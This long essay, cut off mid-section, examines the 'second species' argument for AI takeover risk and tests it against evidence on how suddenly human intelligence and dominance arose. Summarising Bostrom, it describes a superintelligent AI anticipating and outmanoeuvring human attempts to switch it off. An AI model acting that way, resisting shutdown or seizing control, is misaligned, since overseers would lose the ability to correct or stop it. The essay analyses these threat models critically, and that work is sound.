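# Historical precedents for a jump in intelligence, and what they show about the risk of AI takeover

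## The argument from precedent and how to test it

According to the second species argument, artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans would have the same relation to humanity that humanity now has to other animals. People who make the argument cite the rise of humans as a precedent, meaning a past event offered as evidence of what advanced AI might do. One line of apes gained dominance over the other animals, which is the power to decide what happens to them when interests conflict. People who make the argument fear AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes.

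People in this debate also cite small armies that conquered empires, abrupt jumps in technology, and programs that overtook the best human players of board games. The rise of humans is the central precedent, and they mostly use the others to support it or cast doubt on it.

### The kind of AI in question

Programmers used to build AI by writing rules and facts by hand. Developers now train most systems instead, using an algorithm that repeatedly runs the system on data or tasks and adjusts the numbers inside it so that its outputs score a little better. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes the main varieties of training in *If We Succeed* (2022). In supervised learning, the algorithm works from examples paired with the right answers, such as labeled photographs. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives rewards that depend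 on the results, and learns which actions tend to bring more reward. A language model is a very large neural network (a web of simple numerical units, loosely inspired by nerve cells) that learns to predict the next word in a text. Developers usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks.

Narrow AI performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do, or learn to do, most intellectual tasks that people can. The line between the two has blurred, since a single language model can translate, write software and sit exams. The second species argument concerns general AI that is well beyond human ability, which writers in this field call superintelligence.

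### The argument and its authors

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set the argument out in steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 page from a research group that studies the future of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of extinction or of some equally permanent loss.) With its conclusion spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. When humans and other animals conflict, for instance over the use of land, human wishes tend to prevail.
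2. Humans prevail mainly because their cognitive abilities are superior.
3. So if a new "species" surpasses humans in these abilities, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of the future's value will disappear.
4. AI will become that species.
5. Therefore control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of its value will disappear.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which generalizes from a single case. That step also treats humans losing control and the future losing its value as one claim, but humans could lose control to something that then treated them well. The future loses its value only if whatever holds control steers towards outcomes that people would reject, and the first two steps give no evidence about whether it would.

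The worry is about as old as computing. Russell quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that machines would soon outstrip human powers, so that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The comparison with animals owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) attributes human dominance to cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, and adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

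A year later, in the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015), he compared Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word-like symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor. Complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so Bostrom infers that the differences between their brains must be fairly minor, and that minor changes took humans from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. He concludes that a further change in whatever does the thinking could also have enormous consequences. He also answers the objection that people could just switch off a dangerous AI. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to stop humans, but they failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent AI would do this better than humans do.

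Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in the Cato Institute's review, he writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future except the one humans allow them. He asks "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. In his 2022 essay, he argues similarly that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so people face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to get what one wants regardless of what others want or do.

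The label "second species" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) warns that humanity might become only the "second most powerful" species on Earth. Ngo then replaces the slogan with four premises: (1) people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; (2) those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; (3) their goals will be misaligned, meaning they aim at outcomes undesirable by human standards; and (4) building such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future. He claims only that there is a significant chance of all this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it. The second and third premises give a reason why AI control would be bad, which the AI Impacts version lacks.

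In the 2024 essay that opens his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shortens the argument to two lines: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He says this is "very far from airtight logic", but he likes it as an intuition pump, a quick picture that makes a worry vivid ("Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans").

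At the other end of the range, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that conflict between humans and superintelligences is close to inevitable, and that the machines would win as easily as today's programs beat the best human chess players. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Chess is a different precedent from the apes. Programs did overtake people at chess, but in a game with fixed rules, where nobody's survival depended on the result.

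### What makes an analogy strong

When we argue by analogy, we infer that one case (the target) shares a feature with a familiar case (the source) because the two are alike in other ways. In the second species argument, the source is humans among the animals, the target is AI among humans, and the inferred feature is dominance.

Such arguments can't be graded by counting resemblances, because some resemblances are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) concludes that nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for evaluating them, but philosophers have proposed conditions that a good analogy should meet. In 1966, Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally related, in the source, to the feature being inferred, and that no essential part of that causal relationship be known to be missing from the target. She also required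 observable similarities, which the encyclopedia rejects as too narrow because it would exclude analogies in mathematics. Paul Bartha's 2010 account is less strict about causation. It requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature being inferred, some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

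The two accounts lead to nearly the same test for claims about history. Anyone arguing from a precedent has to know what caused the outcome in the source, show that the target resembles the source in that respect, and check that no difference between them would stop the cause from working.

Pharmacology offers an example of a good argument by analogy. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds similar in structure to morphine as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also kill pain, and trials on animals and eventually on people proved him right. The features the two drugs shared plausibly had something to do with how morphine acts on the body. The philosopher Thomas Reid made a weaker argument in 1785 when he suggested that other planets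 might have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Nobody could connect those features with life, so a longer list of the same sort would not have helped.

Reid claimed only that his idea was "not unreasonable". This matters because people use analogies either to show that a hypothesis deserves investigation or to show that it is probable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping these purposes apart. Carlsmith plainly argues only that the idea deserves investigation. Ngo likewise distinguishes how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it, and borrows an example from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people could doubt the message, and doubt that the aliens were hostile, and still have good reason to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares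 predict a catastrophe, and showing that a hypothesis deserves investigation isn't enough to support a prediction, so their case has to rest mainly on other arguments.

The test is hard to apply to the rise of humans because researchers dispute the cause of human dominance, and some credit accumulated culture more than individual brainpower. "Cognitive ability" is also a vague name for a cause. AI Impacts notes that a calculator is better at sums than any human but does not dominate anyone. The argument depends on the particular abilities that produce control, so Ngo's wording is better. He refers to AI surpassing people at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control".

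The most obvious difference between the precedent and AI is that people build AI, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. Carlsmith concedes that his own comparison of AI with arriving aliens also leaves this out, and Bostrom says humanity's one advantage is that it makes the first move. Whether the difference breaks the analogy depends on how well builders can set their systems' goals. Russell argues that they can't do this very well under the usual approach, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective. Outside the laboratory, they have very little chance of stating what people want completely and correctly, and a highly competent machine will pursue the objective they stated. If he is wrong about this, the comparison with gorillas loses most of its force.

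A base rate is how often something happens in a set of past cases, called a reference class. The class of species that came to control the planet through intelligence has only one member, which is too few to give a useful frequency. A wider class, such as all meetings between a more capable group and a less capable one, has many members, but most of them resemble AI in fewer of the ways that matter. The choice of class can therefore determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Textbook guidelines treat several analogies for the same conclusion as stronger than one, so there is some reason to study conquests and technologies alongside apes, provided that each case passes the causal test on its own.

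### Five links, and which conclusions need suddenness

From precedent to policy, the full case has five links:

1. Human evolution included a sudden jump in intelligence.
2. Intelligence caused human dominance.
3. AI will make a similar jump.
4. Greater ability will turn into control.
5. Therefore people should spend resources on the problem now.

An argument that depends on several claims is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of the four factual claims had an illustrative 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Ngo doesn't give figures for his own four premises, but he is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and least confident that those AIs will be autonomous agents with large goals. Comparing AIs with humans makes the weakness of that premise easy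 to miss, because humans already have a drive to survive and thrive, and high intelligence need not bring any wish to rule.

The multiplication understates the case for concern in one respect, because that case doesn't require a sudden jump. Even if there was no jump in human evolution, and AI improves gradually until it is well above human ability, humans still end up as the weaker party if intelligence caused human dominance and ability turns into control. Gorillas would be no better off today if humans had taken ten times as long to surpass them in intelligence. Russell's statement of the gorilla problem doesn't mention speed. Ngo treats the speed of AI development as one of several factors that affect whether misaligned AIs gain control. The others include how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain their use, and how well humans cooperate politically and economically.

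Other conclusions depend on how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Bostrom's talk, which depicts a fast takeoff, AI reaches the level of a mouse after many years of work, then of a chimpanzee, then of a dull human, and a few moments later it has passed Witten. In such a takeoff, people would have almost no chance to notice a mistake and correct it. Russell warns that if an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which machines keep improving themselves) came before people had learned to control even slightly superhuman machines, there would be no time left to solve the problem. A fast takeoff would also make it easier for one system or company to get so far ahead that nobody else could restrain it.

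The word "now" in the last link also depends partly on a fast takeoff. Bostrom wants researchers to solve the control problem before the solution is needed. If takeoff lasted for decades, researchers could study systems of nearly human ability while the stakes were still moderate, and a dollar spent then might do more good than a dollar spent today. Some early work would still be worth funding, because some problems take decades to solve. But the case for it would be an ordinary argument about timing, and much less urgent.

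Popular versions of the argument often assume the jump without defending it. In a 2024 article in the Taipei Times, the economist Edoardo Campanella explains the gorilla problem by saying that humans at some point crossed a threshold beyond which no other primate could compete, and that AI might also cross one without people knowing where it lay. Russell, by contrast, argues in his 2022 essay that there will be "no single moment" at which AI exceeds human intelligence, because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember.

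"Sudden" also needs a definition. Researchers who study technology call a step a discontinuity when it brings as much progress as many years at the earlier rate. This measures a change against the pace before it, so a change over a hundred thousand years could count as abrupt in evolution. But people who have to respond to AI need to know how many months or years they will have. An abrupt rise of humans would bear on that only if whatever made it abrupt also applies to the development of AI.

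## How sudden the rise of human intelligence was

Humans and chimpanzees descend from an ape that lived about 7.43 million years ago, according to *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*. Other estimates differ by a million years or more. Researchers call every species on the human side of the split a hominin. Whether the hominins' rise was sudden depends on what one measures, and many of the dates could be wrong by tens of thousands of years.

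### The record in order

According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of about 350 milliliters, a little smaller than those of living great apes. Brains then hardly grew for about four million years. *Australopithecus*, a small upright hominin of about three million years ago, had a brain of roughly 450 milliliters.

By then hominins were already making stone tools. The oldest found so far, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old (Key 2026, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*). Archaeologists very rarely find the first example of anything, so Key used the spacing of known sites to estimate when toolmaking began. His estimate was 3.89 million years ago, but he warns that such estimates look more precise than they are.

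From about 2.9 million years ago, hominins made Oldowan tools by striking sharp flakes off a stone core. From about 1.75 million years ago, they also made Acheulean hand-axes, which were shaped on both faces. They may have used fire between 1.5 and 1 million years ago, and they certainly did by 780,000 years ago. They were making wooden structures and spears by 400,000 years ago at the latest. Between 320,000 and 280,000 years ago, toolmakers in Kenya and South Africa were using the Levallois technique, preparing a core so that the next blow would release a flake of a planned shape. Key describes the transitions between species and between technologies as "gradual and overlapping".

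Toolmaking could look continuous even if hominins repeatedly lost and reinvented it. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) checked the dates of African Oldowan sites for gaps and found none long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill.

*Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) dates "behaviorally modern" humans, meaning people who used symbols and made complex tools, to about 77,000 years ago, the age of some engraved ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, about 96% of the way through the species' history, and industry began about 250 years ago.

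### Did brains grow steadily or in bursts?

Hominin brains grew about fourfold in seven million years, and nearly all of the growth came in the last two million. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls covering 3.19 million years. He sorted the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, because the dates of the fossils are uncertain by about that much, and found four phases:

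- little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago
- little change from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago
- growth from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago

Brains have shrunk slightly since then.

Gingerich then changed the size of the bins. With 50,000-year bins, he could no longer distinguish the two growth phases from random drift. With 200,000-year bins, the growth phases were clearly directional again, but now the flat phases looked like drift. A single straight line through all the skulls gives steady growth throughout. So the same 233 skulls can support either bursts and pauses or steady growth, depending on how finely one divides the time.

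The speed of change also depends on the time scale. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, but the long-run trend is only about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation because most of the short-term changes cancel out.

Researchers also disagree about whether brains grew within species or when new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls, took body mass into account, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 possible versions of the family tree. They found that brains grew within species, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. They reject the older view that brains grew in brief episodes separated by long periods of no change. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues the opposite, on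 the grounds that growth within species should have produced a smooth curve, whereas the fossils often show no change over long stretches.

Püschel and colleagues have the better case, since they tested whether their result held under different assumptions about dates, body sizes and ancestry. But they had ten or fewer skulls for some species, and any such analysis depends on assigning each fossil to the right species, and specialists dispute those assignments. Gingerich avoided this problem by treating all his skulls as one broad lineage. The dispute matters less for the AI argument, because even the faster of Gingerich's two growth phases took half a million years, or about 20,000 generations.

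Humans seem so far above chimpanzees today partly because every species in between has died out. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, people would probably see a gradual increase in intelligence instead of a sudden jump. The increase would also be uneven. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived in Indonesia between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 milliliters but still made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

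### Neurons and the argument from scale

Volume is a crude measure of a brain, since some animals pack far more neurons (nerve cells) into the same space than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent developed a method for counting neurons called the isotropic fractionator. As *All brains are made of this* explains, researchers break up preserved brain tissue in a detergent solution that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. They count the nuclei in small samples of the resulting liquid, whose total volume they know, and use those counts to estimate the total. A stain shows which nuclei came from neurons.

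The human brain has an average of 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size, so Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) calls it "a scaled-up primate brain". A primate species with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain only 10 or 11 times as large. By this rule, chimpanzees would have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion. Among rodents, a species with ten times as many neurons has a brain about 35 times as large, because the neurons themselves get bigger. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human one would therefore have only about 12 billion neurons.

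This finding matters to people who expect more computing power to make AI abruptly more capable. If humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having three times as much of the same kind of brain, then the minor change behind Bostrom's leap from branches to missiles was a tripling of hardware. AI developers can triple the computing power they use to train a model in about a year. On this view, AI could go from unimpressive to formidable without any new ideas about how to build it.

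These neuron counts are less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men, a sample that only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found, of five elderly women, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. Humans would still have at least twice as many neurons as predicted for chimpanzees, so the argument still holds.

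Elephants are a harder case for the view that the number of neurons in the brain explains intelligence. In her chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal. Two years after it was first published, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. The elephant's cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, held 97.5% of them. If the total number of neurons determined intelligence, elephants would be more intelligent than humans. A defender can reply that only neurons in the cerebral cortex count, and elephants have few of those. But by that measure humans have only about twice as many neurons as chimpanzees, rather than about three times as many. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution*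 gives 16.3 billion cortical neurons for humans and about 8 billion for chimpanzees.

Neurons also changed in structure, not just in number. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reviews evidence that human cortical neurons have longer and more branched dendrites (the fibers that receive signals) than chimpanzee neurons, and about four times as many spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where many connections form. She also describes genes that only humans have in working form, such as the *NOTCH2NL* group. When researchers made the developing mouse cortex produce NOTCH2NL protein, the precursor cells that give rise to neurons multiplied. When they removed two of the genes from lab-grown human brain tissue, the precursor cells turned into neurons too early.

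Genes like these are weak evidence against the scaling argument, because they mostly increase the number of neurons, which helps explain how the brain got bigger. They may also be less special than they seemed, since *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) concludes that *NOTCH2NL* most likely multiplied separately in chimpanzees and gorillas. The extra branches and spines are better evidence of a change in design, and so is timing. Human neurons mature unusually slowly, which probably gives experience longer to shape them, as *Developmental gene expression patterns driving species-specific cortical features* (2026) notes. But Lancaster reports that researchers have yet to confirm any type of neuron that only humans have.

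Evidence of a new design in the human brain wouldn't settle the question of suddenness. If a small change in wiring made the difference, someone could argue that one clever algorithm could produce a similar leap in AI. People watching for warning signs would then have to look for new ideas as well as bigger computers.

The best evidence against the scaling argument comes from Herculano-Houzel's own estimates for extinct hominins. She puts *Australopithecus* and its relatives at 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* at 62 billion, and both *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals at 76 to 90 billion, which is within the modern range. *Homo heidelbergensis* lived hundreds of thousands of years before farming began. If these estimates are even roughly right, hominins had as many neurons as people do now for several hundred thousand years, but made only modest advances in that time, such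 as better spears. Having that many neurons may have been necessary for farming and later developments, but it clearly didn't bring them about quickly.

Brains also use a lot of energy. A human brain needs about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or 516 kilocalories in total, which is around a quarter of what the whole body needs. Herculano-Houzel suggests that hominins could get enough energy for such brains only once they cooked their food. Part of the slowness may therefore reflect a shortage of calories rather than the difficulty of building a better brain.

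### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone tools show more directly what hominins could do. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps in each way of making a tool to find out when hominins came to rely on cumulative culture. This is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone.

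They also estimated a baseline for how many steps a toolmaker can manage without inherited know-how, using chimpanzee tools, the efforts of people with no training in stoneworking, and experiments in which stones were struck at random. The baseline ran from 1 to 6 steps. Hominin tools stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, they took 4 to 7 steps, barely exceeding the baseline. After 600,000 years ago, they took 5 to 18.

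ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that the regular use of hearths and tools with handles date from the same broad period, and that cumulative culture may be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans, in which case *Homo sapiens* inherited it.

This looks like a real acceleration, but it's hard to say how sharp it was. The researchers grouped the tools into long periods, so the rise could have taken most of the 600,000 years. Key also lists planned, standardized flake production at about 900,000 years ago, which is too early for a sudden change at 600,000. Hominins kept using the easy techniques, and a five-step tool is no more complex than one a hominin might have made a million years earlier. The change was at the upper end of the range. Wood, hide and plant fiber mostly rot, so nobody knows whether tools made from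 them would give the same date.

### The revolution that may not have happened

For decades, many archaeologists thought that the real jump came much later. In the best-known version, Richard Klein argued that people with modern skeletons had lived in Africa for more than 100,000 years without behaving very differently from Neanderthals. Then, in his account, art, ornaments, finely worked bone and regular fishing appeared close together around 50,000 years ago, and people spread across the world. Klein attributed this to a genetic mutation that reorganized the brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. Of all the accounts of human origins, this one most resembles a sudden takeoff, because a change in how the brain works, with no change in its size, leads to both the new behavior and the spread.

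Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued against the idea in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They thought that starting in Europe had misled archaeologists, because modern humans arrived there late and brought their skills with them. In Africa, the supposed signs of modernity appear one at a time, in different places, over more than 200,000 years. Later finds have mostly supported their view. The Blombos engravings are about 27,000 years older than Klein's date. Archaeologists used to count worked bone as a modern trait, but Key dates the systematic making of bone tools to 1.5 million years ago.

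Klein could reply that the early finds are scattered, and that people with fully modern minds should have left such things everywhere. The mutation he proposes is hard to rule out, because a change in the brain's wiring leaves no mark on a skull. The favorite candidate has been *FOXP2*, a gene linked to speech. Lancaster discusses signs that natural selection acted on it in humans, but says the evidence is still only correlational.

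In *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will partly disagree with both sides. Going through Africa region by region, they found that new practices appeared in one region, lasted for a while and often vanished, with long periods of little change. They found no threshold at which a modern "package" appeared, and no steady climb across the continent. They think the size of populations and the contact between them explain this better than any change in the brain. Key's 2026 review similarly describes the African record after about 300,000 years ago as complex but regionally varied. One of his examples, the finely made Still Bay spear points of southern Africa, lasted only from 77,000 to 70,000 years ago.

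The case for a sudden change in the brain 50,000 years ago is therefore weak. But Scerri and Will's account gives some reason to doubt that we would see AI coming. If they are right, people had the capacity for complex behavior long before they used it consistently, so anyone who judged them by their tools would have underrated them for most of that time.

### Four measures and three clocks

Doubling time is a fair way to compare how fast very different quantities grow. If a quantity grows from *A* to *B* over a period *T*, its average doubling time is *T* × ln 2 / ln(*B*/*A*).

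Gingerich's straight line for brain volume rises by 0.416 natural-log units per million years, so volume doubles every 0.693 / 0.416 = 1.67 million years. The longest toolmaking sequence went from 7 steps to 18 in the last 600,000 years, or one doubling per 440,000 years. Klotz estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago, compared with over eight billion now. Starting from 300,000, that is nearly 15 doublings, or an average of one every 4,800 years. The most recent doubling, from four billion to eight billion, took 48 years, from 1974 to 2022.

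Estimates of energy use are rougher. The world now uses about 600 exajoules a year, an average of 19 trillion watts. If each forager 70,000 years ago used 250 watts in food and firewood (a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it much), total use has since doubled every 3,900 years on average. The latest doubling took about 40 years.

The table converts these into 25-year generations, the length Gingerich uses, and into shares of the 7.43 million years since the split.

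| Measure | Doubling time in years | In generations | As a share of the time since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume, long-run trend | 1,670,000 | 67,000 | 22% |
| Longest toolmaking sequence, last 600,000 years | 440,000 | 18,000 | 6% |
| Population, average over 70,000 years | 4,800 | 190 | 0.06% |
| Population, latest doubling | 48 | 2 | 0.0006% |
| Energy use, average over 70,000 years | 3,900 | 160 | 0.05% |
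| Energy use, latest doubling | 40 | 1.6 | 0.0005% |

How sudden the rise of humans looks depends on what is measured and how it is plotted. Brain volume took about 35,000 times longer to double than population did in its latest doubling, and both are fair measures of that rise. Population plotted over seven million years stays flat and then shoots straight up, while the logarithm of brain volume rises gently, so someone who wants to show a jump or a gradual climb can choose a plot that does. Even for population alone, the average doubling time is a hundred times longer than the latest one.

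How sudden the change seems also depends on the timescale it is compared with. The 600,000 years since tools became complex are about 8% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, which makes the change seem fairly recent and quick. But they are also 24,000 generations, and twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

Tools come closest to being a discontinuity. Suppose hominins took the whole period from 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago to go from no toolmaking steps to seven. At that rate, adding the next 11 steps should have taken about 4.2 million years. It took at most 600,000, so progress was at least seven times faster than before. But a discontinuity is a single jump, and Paige and Perreault's data don't show that the increase came all at once.

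The energy figures also partly overlap with the population figures. Energy use per person has risen by only about a quarter since the mid-1980s, so most of the latest doubling in total energy use came from population growth.

The human rise looks explosive when measured by people's effects on the world, such as growth in population and energy use. Brain volume and neuron counts measure intelligence more directly, and they grew slowly. Brains had stopped growing by about 10,000 years ago, and nearly all of the growth in population and energy use came after that, so bigger brains can't have triggered it.

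## What made humans dominant

If bigger brains didn't set off the growth in population and energy use, culture is the leading alternative explanation. This is a problem for the second species argument, because if humans became dominant through knowledge that many people built up over thousands of years, a better brain on its own might not have achieved much.

### Two explanations

Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who study the mind as a product of evolution, attribute human dominance mainly to individual intelligence. They argue that other animals have minds suited to particular problems, whereas humans can reason about cause and effect. This lets humans invent traps, weapons and ways to remove poison from plants wherever they live. People also learn from each other, so they can use a discovery without each having to make it themselves.

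In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) agree that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee. But they don't think this explains how a tropical species reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago and nearly every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago. They argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of those places, and they credit cumulative culture instead.

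Copying alone isn't enough to make a population better off. Suppose the right behavior brings a benefit *b*, and working it out for yourself takes effort that reduces the benefit by *c*, so a learner ends up with *b* − *c*. An imitator avoids that effort but gets *b* only if the copied behavior still suits the surroundings, which has probability *q*. As imitators multiply, they increasingly copy other imitators, whose information is out of date, and *q* falls. Imitators stop spreading when *qb* = *b* − *c*. Everyone then gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as if nobody had ever copied anything.

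So people have to copy selectively. They can work things out when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can start from an inherited design and improve it slightly, which is much easier than starting from nothing, because unless a bow is already perfect, about half of tiny random changes will improve it. They can also copy whoever does best without knowing why. In 1824, Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, fixed a rudder to his kayak to hold it steady while he aimed a gun. It didn't work very well. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but their rudders were worse, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders worked, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into the modern kayak keel.

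The number of people also matters. A small group produces fewer good ideas and is more likely to lose the ones it has by chance. Henrich put this into a formula in 2004. If everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577)

where *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how much skill a typical copy loses, and β is how much the copies vary. Skill grows only if *N* is larger than exp(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, that means about 1,670 people. If it is nine times β, it means about 4,550.

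*N* is the number of people in contact with each other, so scattered bands can act as one large population if they visit each other. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) argues that hunter-gatherers developed cumulative culture this way, because they move often between camps and live with many people who aren't relatives. Once knowledge lets a population feed more people, there are more people to learn from, and both knowledge and population grow faster. This feedback would produce explosive growth with no change in the brain.

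### Toddlers against apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, they should outdo apes at everything. If evolution mainly gave humans a talent for learning from others, young children should outdo apes at social tasks first. Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in all, to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned objects, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and others concerned people, such as following someone's gaze.

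| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone tried and failed to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

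The children did much better than the apes at learning by watching, the skill that the cultural account depends on. But they also did better at the three tasks that required judging causes before acting. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the human specialty could instead be understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts, which would bring their result closer to Pinker's view.

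The tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with much more mature apes. It can't show how much of adult humans' ability comes from culture and how much from further brain development. The tests may also be too coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests. A test that barely separates monkeys from apes could easily miss a difference in reasoning between apes and children.

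### Starving in a land of plenty

Henrich and his colleagues often cite explorers who died where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, three years' food and a large library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd writes in *Culture* that Inuit have raised children in that region for at least 700 years.

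The Inuit could do so because they knew a great deal. They made winter clothing from caribou skins taken in the fall, when the fur is the right thickness. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there was no wood. To catch a seal, a hunter found its breathing hole under the snow, checked by smell that the seal still used it, felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler, laid a bit of down across the opening and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Franklin's men had the same kind of brains and about two years to work this out, but failed. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress, hunt seals and drive dogs, and survived with his whole crew.

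The comparison isn't entirely fair. Amundsen had only six companions, and the Inuit there lived in small groups because the land was poor even by Arctic standards. Perhaps no one could have fed 129 men from it.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The community lived without these tools for about 40 years. People remembered them and had plenty of caribou and fish to use them on, but didn't know how to make them. In about 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. Boyd and colleagues report that the population had been falling before then and grew afterward. The epidemic may explain some of the fall, but the people plainly wanted the tools, since they adopted them at once.

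Everyone in both cases had a human brain, so comparing them can show that culture matters but not that brains are unimportant. Nobody has tested whether chimpanzees could learn to survive on King William Island from the Inuit who taught Amundsen, but I think it's clear that they couldn't.

### Did Tasmania forget?

Tasmania is the best-known case of a population losing its technology. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich argues that its people then had too few others to learn from, so their tools became simpler over thousands of years.

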